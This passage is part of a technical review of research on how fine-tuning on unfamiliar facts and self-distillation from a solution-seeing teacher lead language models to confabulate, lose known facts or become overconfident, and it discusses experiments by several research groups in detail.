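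At least half of the unsupported replies in each collection expressed opinions, feelings or personal experience, so these percentages should not be read as rates of confabulation. A person who writes "I love that film" hasn't made a factual error, even though the passage doesn't support the statement. A model that writes the same sentence has made something up, but not the kind of checkable false claim at issue in the letters.

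CTRL, the only model whose rate fell well below that of its references, was trained with labels showing how closely each reply kept to the passage. It could therefore learn both styles and use the more faithful one on request. On Wizard of Wikipedia this lowered its rate to 36.0%, but 42.0% of its replies ignored the flow of the conversation, often by copying large parts of the passage.

Audits like these can establish how many references contain details the source doesn't determine, and whether a model's output resembles those references. But every model in the comparison trained on the same references, so there is no way to tell how much of the fabrication they caused. The four XSum models still differed in faithfulness, and the one with the most pretraining was the most faithful. To isolate the effect of the references, researchers have to change or filter them and train again.

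### "The evidence is current to"

The link to training is easier to see when models reproduce an unusual phrase. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, publishes plain-language summaries alongside the technical abstracts of its reviews. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) studied models trained to write the summary from the abstract. Some of the reference summaries contain the phrase "The evidence is current to", followed by a date. The date is not in the abstract or anything else the model receives.

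For one abstract about infusing fluid into the womb during labour, a fine-tuned model wrote that the evidence was up to date as of February 2019. Another system trained for the same task gave September 2016. A third gave May 2017 near the start of its summary and March 2017 further on. At most one of these dates can be right, and the third system's contradiction suggests that its dates were arbitrary.

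The date is like the month in the hospital letters, because only the people who wrote the references knew when the search for evidence had ended. The models probably got such a specific sentence from the references.

Flores and Cohan also measured the loss on individual words. After one pass of fine-tuning, the average loss on names, dates and numbers in Cochrane references with unsupported details was 1.59 nats for those missing from the abstract and 0.33 for those it contained. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.20 and 0.72. The model's predictions were evidently less certain for details it had to guess, yet its summaries stated a date without any sign of doubt. On XSum, the loss was lower on unsupported details, so a high loss does not reliably indicate that a detail lacks support.

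They also used software to look for names, dates and numbers in the references and outputs of five datasets that didn't appear in the input. In Cochrane, 68 of 100 references had at least one, as did 69% of the fine-tuned model's summaries. In three other datasets, the two rates were within about six percentage points of each other. One of these was for simplifying single sentences, and both of its rates were below 20%. In the fifth, which was for simplifying medical text, the rates were 80% for references but only 36% for outputs. The similar rates in the other four would be expected if models learn from references how often to add such details. But the kind of task may also affect both rates, since someone simplifying a single sentence has little reason to add a new name.

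Image captions and subtitles can also contain details that the image or audio doesn't determine. A photographer's caption may name a village that can't be identified from the picture, and a subtitle file may end with a translator's credit that nobody speaks. Suppose 5% of the training recordings that end in silence have such a credit in their subtitles, and nothing in the audio indicates which ones. A speech model that learns this rate and samples its transcripts will add words that nobody said to about 5% of recordings that end in silence.

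## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

When a document breaks off or an appointment book is missing, every model lacks the same information. In fine-tuning, whether a target is undetermined can also depend on what a model learned in pretraining. A model that read about a provincial chess tournament in pretraining may recall who won it, but a model that didn't can only guess the first time it trains on this unfamiliar example. Gao's argument implies that such examples teach models to guess. Experiments partly support this, but they also show a separate effect, in which learning new facts damages a model's memory of old ones.

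### The blind guess

An unfamiliar example is hard to learn because nothing in the pretrained weights connects the question with its answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model can still reduce its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions receive. They call the best prediction of this kind an intelligent "blind guess":

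blind guess = the distribution P that minimises the sum of loss(P, target) over all unfamiliar examples

P is the same for every question, so it depends only on the targets. With cross-entropy loss, the best P gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar targets. For example, if 100 unfamiliar questions ask for a country and the targets are France 50 times, Italy 30 times and Spain 20 times, the blind guess gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that models learn this guess during fine-tuning and fall back on it whenever they later get an unfamiliar question.

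They tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, A to D. Before fine-tuning, they measured the probability the model gave the right letter, and classed a question as unfamiliar if this was below about 0.70. They then fine-tuned one model on targets spread evenly over the four letters. They fine-tuned another with the same even spread for familiar examples, but with B as the target for half of the unfamiliar examples and C for the other half.

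Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the even spread approached 25% for each letter, and the other model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. The training runs differed only in the targets of the unfamiliar examples, so those targets must have determined the models' predictions on unfamiliar questions.

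Kang and colleagues ran a further test on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short written answers. They counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six of the 12 answers they sampled from the pretrained model were wrong. They then compared three sets of training targets.

| Fine-tuning targets | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | Increasingly wrong answers |
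| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for familiar ones | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed without regard to familiarity | A mixture of wrong answers and "I don't know" |

The model trained to say "I don't know" to randomly chosen questions said it about as often for familiar questions as for unfamiliar ones. Like the hospital's model with "month not recorded", it learned how often to use the phrase but not when. The model trained to say "I don't know" only to unfamiliar questions also said it to new unfamiliar questions, even though nobody had marked them as unfamiliar. Llama 2 must therefore have had some internal signal of what it knew, and fine-tuning connected the phrase to that signal. Kang and colleagues found the same dependence on unfamiliar examples when they trained models with rewards.

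However, all of these training sets contained unfamiliar examples. The comparison shows that the targets of those examples shape how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. It does not show that a model trained without them would decline to answer, since a training set of only familiar questions and their answers would contain no examples of declining. Kang and colleagues note that their hypothesis describes questions that are entirely unfamiliar, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

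### How new facts affect old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied whether training a model on facts it did not know would make it get questions wrong that it could already answer.

They first sorted questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, knew the answers. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four sample questions with answers. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers, or 170 per question.

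| Category | Share of questions | Correct answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 24% | Greedy answer right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | 23% | Greedy answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | 17% | Greedy answer never right, sampled answer sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
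| Unknown | 36% | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 examples with different shares of Unknown ones. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, a model trained without the Unknown examples was almost equally accurate. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and the Unknown ones now reduced its accuracy, by more when the training set contained more of them. Models trained only on the known examples barely got worse between the peak and the fiftieth pass.

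A simple linear formula captured most of the variation in test accuracy:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Learning Unknown examples that make up a tenth of the training set is associated with a loss of about 0.8 percentage points in accuracy. The harm was greatest when every training example was Unknown. In that case, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training set. When every training example was HighlyKnown, it fell from 98.7% to 98.4%.

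Fine-tuning on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning new answers to "Where is this place located?" could reduce accuracy on "Who founded this company?" Accuracy fell by up to six points on these questions, compared with up to 14 on the kinds used in training. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge didn't support.

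Gekhman and colleagues' measurements can't establish that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to confabulate, because a right answer can become a wrong one for several reasons. They counted an error as a hallucination whether the model had forgotten the fact or still stored it but failed to retrieve it. The training data in the main experiments also contained no examples of declining to answer. In a separate test, they replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know", and accuracy on the questions the model did answer no longer fell with longer training. But this change removes both the practice in guessing and the new facts, so it doesn't show which of them had lowered accuracy.

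### Confidence about strangers

Researchers can control exactly which facts a model has seen by training it on biographies of invented people. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models in *How do language models learn facts?* Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and a university, none of which could be inferred from the others. A model that had learned how common each university was, but nothing about individuals, would have a loss equal to the entropy of the distribution of universities. They call this the "no knowledge" baseline.

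The loss fell quickly to this baseline and stayed there for some time, then dropped below it as the model began to learn about individuals. At about the same time, the loss on people absent from the training data rose above the baseline, because the model had become too confident in wrong details about them. It was still less confident about them than about people it had learned about.

This can be consistent with the blind-guess hypothesis, even though a model that fell back on the overall frequencies would stay at the baseline for strangers. Training favors a blind guess only on examples that the model can't answer individually. During the plateau, that is all of them. Once the model has learned nearly everyone in its data, the overall frequencies are the best prediction for hardly any examples, so little in the loss keeps its predictions for strangers at those frequencies.

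In this experiment, the same people reappeared in differently worded biographies, so the facts about them, unlike the hospital appointments, were not one-off details. Leaving one-off details out of the loss would therefore not have prevented this overconfidence.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining didn't cause this collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

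To locate the damage, they examined the model's attention patterns, which hardly changed. They also reproduced the main results by training a tiny network with no attention to match random keys with random values. They concluded that new facts corrupt old ones mostly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store associations.

### Similar names interfere with each other

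In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested why models lose old facts. Gekhman also worked on the 2024 paper, but the newer experiments favour a different explanation.

In most of its experiments, the group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, then tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Test accuracy rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained no Unknown questions, the final accuracy was 95.8%.

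The group considered three explanations:

- Learned behaviour: every training example rewards giving an answer, so the model gets into the habit of answering without relying on what it knows. The damage should then be similar whatever the new facts look like.
- Limited capacity: new facts push old ones out of a store that is nearly full. The damage should then be widespread and grow with the number of new facts.
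- Interference: learning a fact about one name also changes the answers for names that the model represents in a similar way. The damage should then depend on how much the new names resemble the old ones.

To separate these explanations, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers reduced it by zero to four points at every size tested. The results changed little when the group replaced the real countries with invented names or random labels. Realistic place names still caused losses of 38 to 41 points, and identifiers about four.

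These results count against the capacity explanation, since the model could store a million facts about identifiers while forgetting few old ones. They also count against the explanation that the model learns a general habit of ignoring what it knows, because it got the same practice in answering from both sets of facts.

The group then made two sets of names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representations of the new names resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

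| New names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts in 2024 because they feared that these would behave differently from real ones. The results show that their concern was reasonable, since changing only the spelling can make the damage several times larger or smaller.

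### How one fact can disturb another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key vector k, and each possible answer, such as Italy, has an output vector u. The store is a matrix W, and the score of answer y for subject x is:

score = u_y · (W k_x)

The answer with the highest score wins. Suppose the model now learns that new subject j has answer a. One training step changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by approximately:

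change = η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The bracketed expression measures how strongly the step favours answer y. The final factor, the overlap between the two subjects' keys, determines how much of that effect carries over to the old subject.

If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for Greece as the location of Milan also rises, because Bergadena and Milan have similar keys. If that score rises far enough, it exceeds the score for Italy. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece can involve an equally large update, but it has much less effect on the score for Milan.

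New facts with different answers push in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. Under the group's approximations, the typical disturbance is proportional to the typical overlap and to the square root of the number of new facts, so twice the overlap or four times as many facts would double it. An old fact survives if its answer leads the next-best one by more than the disturbance.

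The theory predicts that a model will lose weakly held facts first. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from about 64% to 43%, a larger drop than on HighlyKnown questions. The group treats the theory as a guide to which facts are most at risk, not to how many the model will lose.

### Learning without forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues also tried two ways of limiting the damage. One was to train only the attention layers and leave the feed-forward layers unchanged. The other was self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known questions, so that it learned the format, and kept a frozen copy. They then trained it on the full mixture with an added penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

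loss = cross-entropy on the targets + KL divergence between the copy's probabilities and the model's

| Training | Unknown training facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| No Unknown facts in the data | n/a | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. With self-distillation, the model learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones ended only about two points below the 93% peak. Penalizing changes to the model's weights, instead of changes to its predictions, left accuracy on the old facts at only about 81%.

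The results were similar for two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced their accuracy on held-out known facts to about 85%, while self-distillation kept it at about 95%. However, training all the attention layers no longer gave enough protection, so the group had to train only one type of weight matrix within them.

The damage may be smaller with ordinary instruction data, which contains fewer isolated facts. The group fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of requests with example responses. Accuracy on known facts, tested with only 229 questions, ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its level before fine-tuning. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 1.7 points below the peak and above its starting level.

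### Lost facts and questions never known

These experiments give good evidence that interference causes models to lose facts, but they don't refute Kang and colleagues' blind-guess hypothesis. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. That hypothesis is about questions the model could never answer, and it predicts no loss of well-known facts. The results with invented places count against a broader idea, closer to Gekhman and colleagues' interpretation, that practice in guessing makes a model guess even when it knows the answer.

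The attention-only training results also count against that broader idea. The model was trained on all 8,000 Unknown questions and their answers, but it learned almost none of them and kept its old facts, so exposure to unfamiliar targets was evidently not enough to cause the damage.

A model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from "Milan", so it might learn to guess about identifiers without changing how it answers questions about cities. The test with intermediate names doesn't rule this out, because names that overlap more with real ones also look more like places.

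Conversely, interference doesn't explain why Kang and colleagues' model moved towards B and C on unfamiliar questions. The model had little or no knowledge of the answers to lose, and its response followed the targets of other unfamiliar examples. Both effects could therefore occur in the same model. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model give wrong answers to 150 of 1,000 questions it used to answer correctly, and also makes it decline only 100 of 1,000 questions it never knew the answers to, instead of 600. Kaplan and colleagues' method would detect only the lost facts, and a test limited to unfamiliar questions would detect only the increase in guessing.

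A model may still store a fact even if it answers the question wrongly after fine-tuning. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented people and then fine-tuned them on questions about others. When fine-tuning began with unknown facts and ended with known ones, which made up 20% of the data, accuracy on questions about a separate test group came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples gave lower accuracy. The people in the test group didn't appear in this fine-tuning, so the model must have kept the facts about them from its earlier training.

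Dang and colleagues found that models paid less attention to the name in a question after learning unknown facts, and that the known examples at the end restored this attention. Zucchet and colleagues found almost no change in attention. They may disagree because they used different models and training data, and neither result shows that all the damage happens in one place. Dang's and Kaplan's groups both found that similarity matters. In Dang's experiments, the damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording, even if their meaning was different.

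Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers without removing much knowledge. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, trained three chat models on short answers about new facts. Scores on four tests that required written responses fell by 35 points on average, while scores on MMLU, measured by comparing the probabilities of the options, fell by only 0.4. The models had learned to be brief, and their median response on one instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. Training on familiar questions with equally short answers might have had the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that unfamiliar facts were responsible.

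### Measuring both effects

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide more realistic evidence on guessing in *Stick to What You Know*. They split example responses from an instruction dataset into individual claims and asked a pretrained model several questions about each one. They then removed the claims the model couldn't recall consistently and fine-tuned it on the rewritten responses.

When asked for biographies of 500 people, a model trained on the original responses declined four times, and the person's Wikipedia page supported 36.0% of its claims. The model trained on the rewritten responses declined 252 times, and 56.2% of its claims were supported, but it made about half as many supported claims in total (2,561 versus 5,061).

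Some of this caution may have come from refusals in the training data, because the rewriting model could replace a response with a refusal if too little of it remained. Another method in the same comparison, which removed claims the model gave a low probability, raised the share of supported claims to 45.1% with only three refusals. The biographies also don't separate the two effects, because Becker and colleagues didn't sort the test facts by whether the model knew them before fine-tuning.

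An experiment to measure both effects could sort questions as Gekhman and colleagues did, then set aside some HighlyKnown and some Unknown ones for testing. Every version of the model would train on the same answered familiar questions and the same examples of saying "I don't know" to other unfamiliar questions, so that each could decline. One version would also train on unfamiliar questions with their true answers, and another on an equal number of extra familiar questions. The researchers would then count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for the two groups of test questions. Interference would appear as more wrong answers to HighlyKnown questions from the version trained on unfamiliar answers, and learned guessing as fewer refusals on Unknown ones.

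A third version could train on the unfamiliar questions while updating only its attention layers, or a single type of matrix within them. It would see the same targets but learn few of the new facts. If it kept its old knowledge but declined less often on Unknown questions, this would show that training on unfamiliar targets can teach a model to guess without damaging its memory.

Asking each test question several times would also help distinguish confabulations from other false answers. If training on new facts has made Greece much more probable than Italy as the country Milan is in, the model may output Greece every time, which is false but not a confabulation. A blind guess among many possible answers would usually change from one sample to the next.

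## Learning from a teacher who has seen the answer

In those fine-tuning experiments, datasets supplied answers that the model couldn't already produce. Another copy of the model can also supply such answers. Developers give one copy, the privileged teacher, a correct solution. They then train another copy, the student, which gets only the question, to match the teacher's token probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues also used a frozen copy as a teacher to protect old facts, but both of their copies got the same text. With a privileged teacher, the targets depend on information that the student lacks.

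### How self-distillation works

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the usual procedure for mathematics problems:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt, often limited to about 1,000 tokens.
2. The teacher receives the problem, a correct solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing itself. At each position in the attempt, it computes how likely every possible token is to come next.
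3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed or slowly follow the student's.

The student gets a target for every token it writes, whereas reinforcement learning for mathematics usually gives one reward per attempt, based on the final answer. Developers also don't need a second, stronger model, because the teacher's only advantage is having seen the answer.

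In the hospital example, the teacher would see the appointment book, while the student would see only the record. A student that can't solve a problem unaided is in the same position when only the teacher sees the worked solution.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on the order in which one takes them. If q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's:

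forward KL = sum over tokens of q × ln(q ÷ p)

reverse KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The averaging proof by Hossain and colleagues applies to forward KL, where the student's best prediction is the average of the teacher's distributions across the possible hidden answers. With reverse KL, the best prediction is the geometric mean of those distributions, rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose again that the appointment book is blank for 30% of patients, and the record doesn't show which ones. The student can either name a month or write "month not recorded". The teacher sees the book and gives the right option a probability of 0.99.

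- With forward KL, the student's best probability for "month not recorded" is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.30.
- With reverse KL, we average the logarithms of the teacher's odds. The odds on "month not recorded" are 99 to 1 for a blank entry and 1 to 99 for a booked month, so the average is 0.3 × ln 99 − 0.7 × ln 99, or −1.84. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.14.

The difference grows as the teacher becomes more certain.

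| Teacher's probability for the right option | Student's "month not recorded", forward KL | Student's "month not recorded", reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the student trained with reverse KL names a month in 94% of letters, although only 70% of patients have one booked. The rarer option, here admitting ignorance, almost disappears.

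Forward and reverse KL can teach a student the same probabilities for a single token. If all twelve months are equally common and the teacher is equally sure of whichever month is booked, both directions give every month a probability of one-twelfth. Researchers often say that forward KL makes a student cover everything the teacher might do, while reverse KL makes it settle on one option, but this is too strong for the choice of a single token. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the two in roughly these terms.

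Actual training also departs from these formulas. Many implementations cap how much any one token can add to the loss, and Hossain and colleagues found that a common cap removed more than 90% of the positive contributions. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared forward KL, reverse KL and a compromise between them on seven models. Each direction gave the best average accuracy for three models, and the compromise was best for the other one.

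Even with forward KL, the student can't learn doubt that none of the teacher's distributions contain, so Gao's argument about human experts also applies to a teacher that is a copy of the student.

### Fewer words of doubt

A model solving a hard problem often writes "wait" or "maybe" before trying another approach. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how the use of such words changes when the model can see a solution. They chose 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in one-eighth to half of its attempts, and counted how often ten words appeared, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check".

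| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The written solution, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response it had written after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Most of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 is due to shorter responses, but the count per 1,000 tokens still fell from about 14 to about 5. This is easy to explain, since a model that can see the solution has less reason to check its work or look for alternatives.

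Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 of its own correct responses. It had written the first set unaided and the second with the full solution in view. The table gives the resulting scores on four sets of competition and textbook problems, two of them from AIME, an American school competition.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
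| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unaided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Solution-guided responses | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, and Robert and Qader warn that scores on it can differ by up to 15 points between random seeds. Training on the guided responses lowered scores by far more than that, and did so on all four tests. Correct training targets can evidently make a model worse if the model could not have produced them from the information it has when it is used.

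However, the unaided responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000, so the second model may have failed because it learned to stop early, whether or not it also learned to sound sure. A fairer comparison would use guided and unaided responses of equal length.

Kim and colleagues also tested the words of doubt directly, by penalising the model for using any of the ten, even in a correct attempt. They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards attempts with the right final answer. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is the study's best evidence that losing these words does harm, because there was no privileged teacher to change anything else. But it doesn't show whether accuracy fell because the model expressed less doubt or because its responses were shorter, and penalising the word "check"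 may also discourage the model from checking its work.

The teacher's probabilities show how self-distillation could remove these words. Where the student began a sentence with "Hmm", the two copies' predictions differed up to 6.8 times as much as on an average token. Asking the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible raised its use of these words from 8.8 to only 31.4 per response, and students trained with that teacher still got much worse.

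In chemistry, self-distillation shortened responses and improved results, so it doesn't always reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues note that the chemistry questions covered only six types of problem, and the same types appeared in training and testing. They suggest that a model needs to express doubt mainly when problems are varied or new.

All these results measure accuracy. More wrong answers may mean more false statements, but the experiments don't record how plainly the model stated its wrong answers or whether it would have answered differently on another attempt. The results are therefore evidence about reasoning, and only indirectly about confabulation.

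### Confidence before and after training

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, looked at stated confidence. They had models end each response with a figure such as "Confidence: 0.85", so self-distillation trained the student to match the teacher's confidence as well as its reasoning. They argue in three propositions that this makes a model overconfident:

1. If the hidden information helps to predict whether an answer will be right, nobody can work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone. The best estimate from the question is the student's own chance of success.
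2. The teacher's predictions have lower entropy than predictions based on the question alone. A student that matches them by minimising reverse KL must make its own probabilities artificially sharp.
3. Developers choose hidden information that helps, such as correct solutions. The teacher therefore succeeds more often than the student, and its confidence is too high for the student to copy.

The third proposition matters most. The first holds only if the teacher succeeds no more often than the student on average, in which case copying the teacher's average confidence would leave the student well calibrated. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model was right 98% of the time with the full solution and 30% without it. A teacher could accurately state a confidence of 0.98 on each of those problems, so its average confidence would also be 0.98, far above the student's 30% success rate.

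The second proposition is too strong. Reverse KL can sharpen a student's probabilities, as it did with "month not recorded", but it leaves twelve equally likely months at one-twelfth each. Kim and colleagues also found that self-distillation lowered the average entropy of one model's next-token predictions from 0.378 to 0.248 but barely changed another's, from 0.100 to 0.099.

Zhang and colleagues tested two models on science questions and on choosing software tools. They used two training methods, SDFT, in which the teacher sees an expert's demonstration, and SDPO, in which it sees successful attempts or feedback. Each cell below gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

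| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 − 31.0 = 58.7 | 97.2 − 49.1 = 48.1 | 93.5 − 80.6 = 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1 − 64.7 = 32.4 | 99.6 − 67.6 = 32.0 | 97.3 − 66.2 = 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1 − 33.8 = 49.3 | 88.2 − 45.2 = 43.0 | 94.9 − 63.0 = 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1 − 54.4 = 36.7 | 98.1 − 67.6 = 30.5 | 98.5 − 68.0 = 30.5 |

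In every row, confidence rose but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank, sometimes only slightly. Zhang and colleagues write that self-distillation widens this gap, but their own figures show the opposite. The expected calibration error also fell in all eight comparisons.

The figures do support the narrower claim that self-distillation pushes a model's stated confidence towards 100% whether or not its accuracy justifies it. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B got 32.4% of the tool questions wrong while stating an average confidence of 99.6%. Even if it stated 100% confidence in every right answer, its average confidence in the wrong ones must have been at least 98%. On the same task, the chance that a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, largely because so many answers tied near 100%. But this measure rose in two of the four SDFT comparisons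 and in all four SDPO comparisons.

The results also don't show that the hidden information caused the overconfidence. Models trained with GRPO, which has no privileged teacher, had calibration errors of 0.169 to 0.353, compared with 0.157 to 0.314 for SDPO. Rewarding right answers may be enough to produce similar overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's measured success rate, would address the problem in either case.

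### Where the solution helps the teacher

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the teacher gains from seeing the solution. They cut off a student's attempts at points between 10% and 90% of their length and had the same model continue them, with or without extra information. The figures are for a model with 1.7 billion weights.

| Information for the continuation | Right answer after a failed attempt | Right answer after a correct attempt |
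|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 95% |
| Full solution | 77% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 91% |

The solution makes a large difference when the student has gone wrong and very little when it is on the right track. About 72% of the attempts used in training never reached a right answer, mostly because they ran into the length limit. Self-distillation therefore mostly trains the student where the teacher is likely to be relying on the solution, which the student can't see.

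Training only on attempts that reached the right answer should avoid much of this. Hossain and colleagues tried it, usually showing the teacher one of the student's unsuccessful attempts instead of a written solution. The average score across three competitions rose by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, compared with 3.1, 2.0 and 0.1 points for ordinary self-distillation. Most of these scores come from a single training run, and the researchers don't consider the difference for the smallest model conclusive.

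In the smallest model, entropy rose to 0.70 under ordinary self-distillation but only to 0.49 under the new method. Ordinary self-distillation here used forward KL, so a student averaging over solutions it can't see should have higher entropy. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite effect, sharpening, for reverse KL.

Other results suggest that the hidden solution does not cause every change. Li and colleagues trained five models with a teacher that saw either the right solution or the solution to an unrelated problem. When attempts were limited to 1,024 tokens, average accuracy was 48.6% with the right solution and 48.5% with the unrelated one, both about one point below the untrained models. When attempts were limited to 256 tokens, it was 50.5% with the right solution and 48.9% with the unrelated one.

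They also gave the teacher only a final answer, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 42.2% with one set of wrong ones. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, it fell from 63.5% to 57.4% and 58.9%, respectively. The teacher's prompt seems to have changed the student mainly through its format or instructions, since a wrong answer can't have taught the student the right one.

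Self-distillation also tended to make responses longer in Li and colleagues' experiments, but it made them shorter in Kim and colleagues'. The studies used different loss functions, and Kim and colleagues allowed attempts of up to 20,480 tokens. A teacher that has seen the answer can therefore make a model express less doubt, but whether it does depends on how developers set up the training.

### Giving both sides a solution to look at

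*DAPD* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly counts one kind of false assertion, which it calls a "wrong claim". In a wrong claim, the model says that its derivation has failed, then gives an answer from memory or some outside source, and that answer is wrong. Ordinary guesses don't count. For example, after failing to solve a geometry problem, one model wrote "I recall that the answer is likely 36/7" and then gave 43 as its final answer, when the correct answer was 127.

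Wu and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3 by ordinary self-distillation and collected 5,400 responses to competition problems at each checkpoint. They found four wrong claims before training and 20 after 300 steps. Accuracy fell from 60.6% to 53.2% over the same period. Wrong claims were too rare to explain much of this fall, since they made up 0.37% of responses at the end.

To test whether unequal information was the cause, they left the teacher unchanged and showed the student its own finished attempt, so that both had a complete response to look at. The number of wrong claims at the last two checkpoints fell from 33 to 18 (45%), and accuracy at the final checkpoint rose from 53.2% to 59.5%. Their full method, DAPD, adds terms that link the model's predictions with a response in view to its predictions without one, and also trains on the text of the correct solutions. It reduced wrong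 claims to nine (73%), with a final accuracy of 60.9%.

These counts are small, but they fit the idea that a student can learn to act as if it had information that only its teacher had. But the matched version trains the model's predictions for a situation that never occurs in use, in which its finished attempt is already in the context. Its ordinary predictions change only because they depend on the same weights, so the model may instead have made fewer wrong claims because training altered its ordinary behaviour less.

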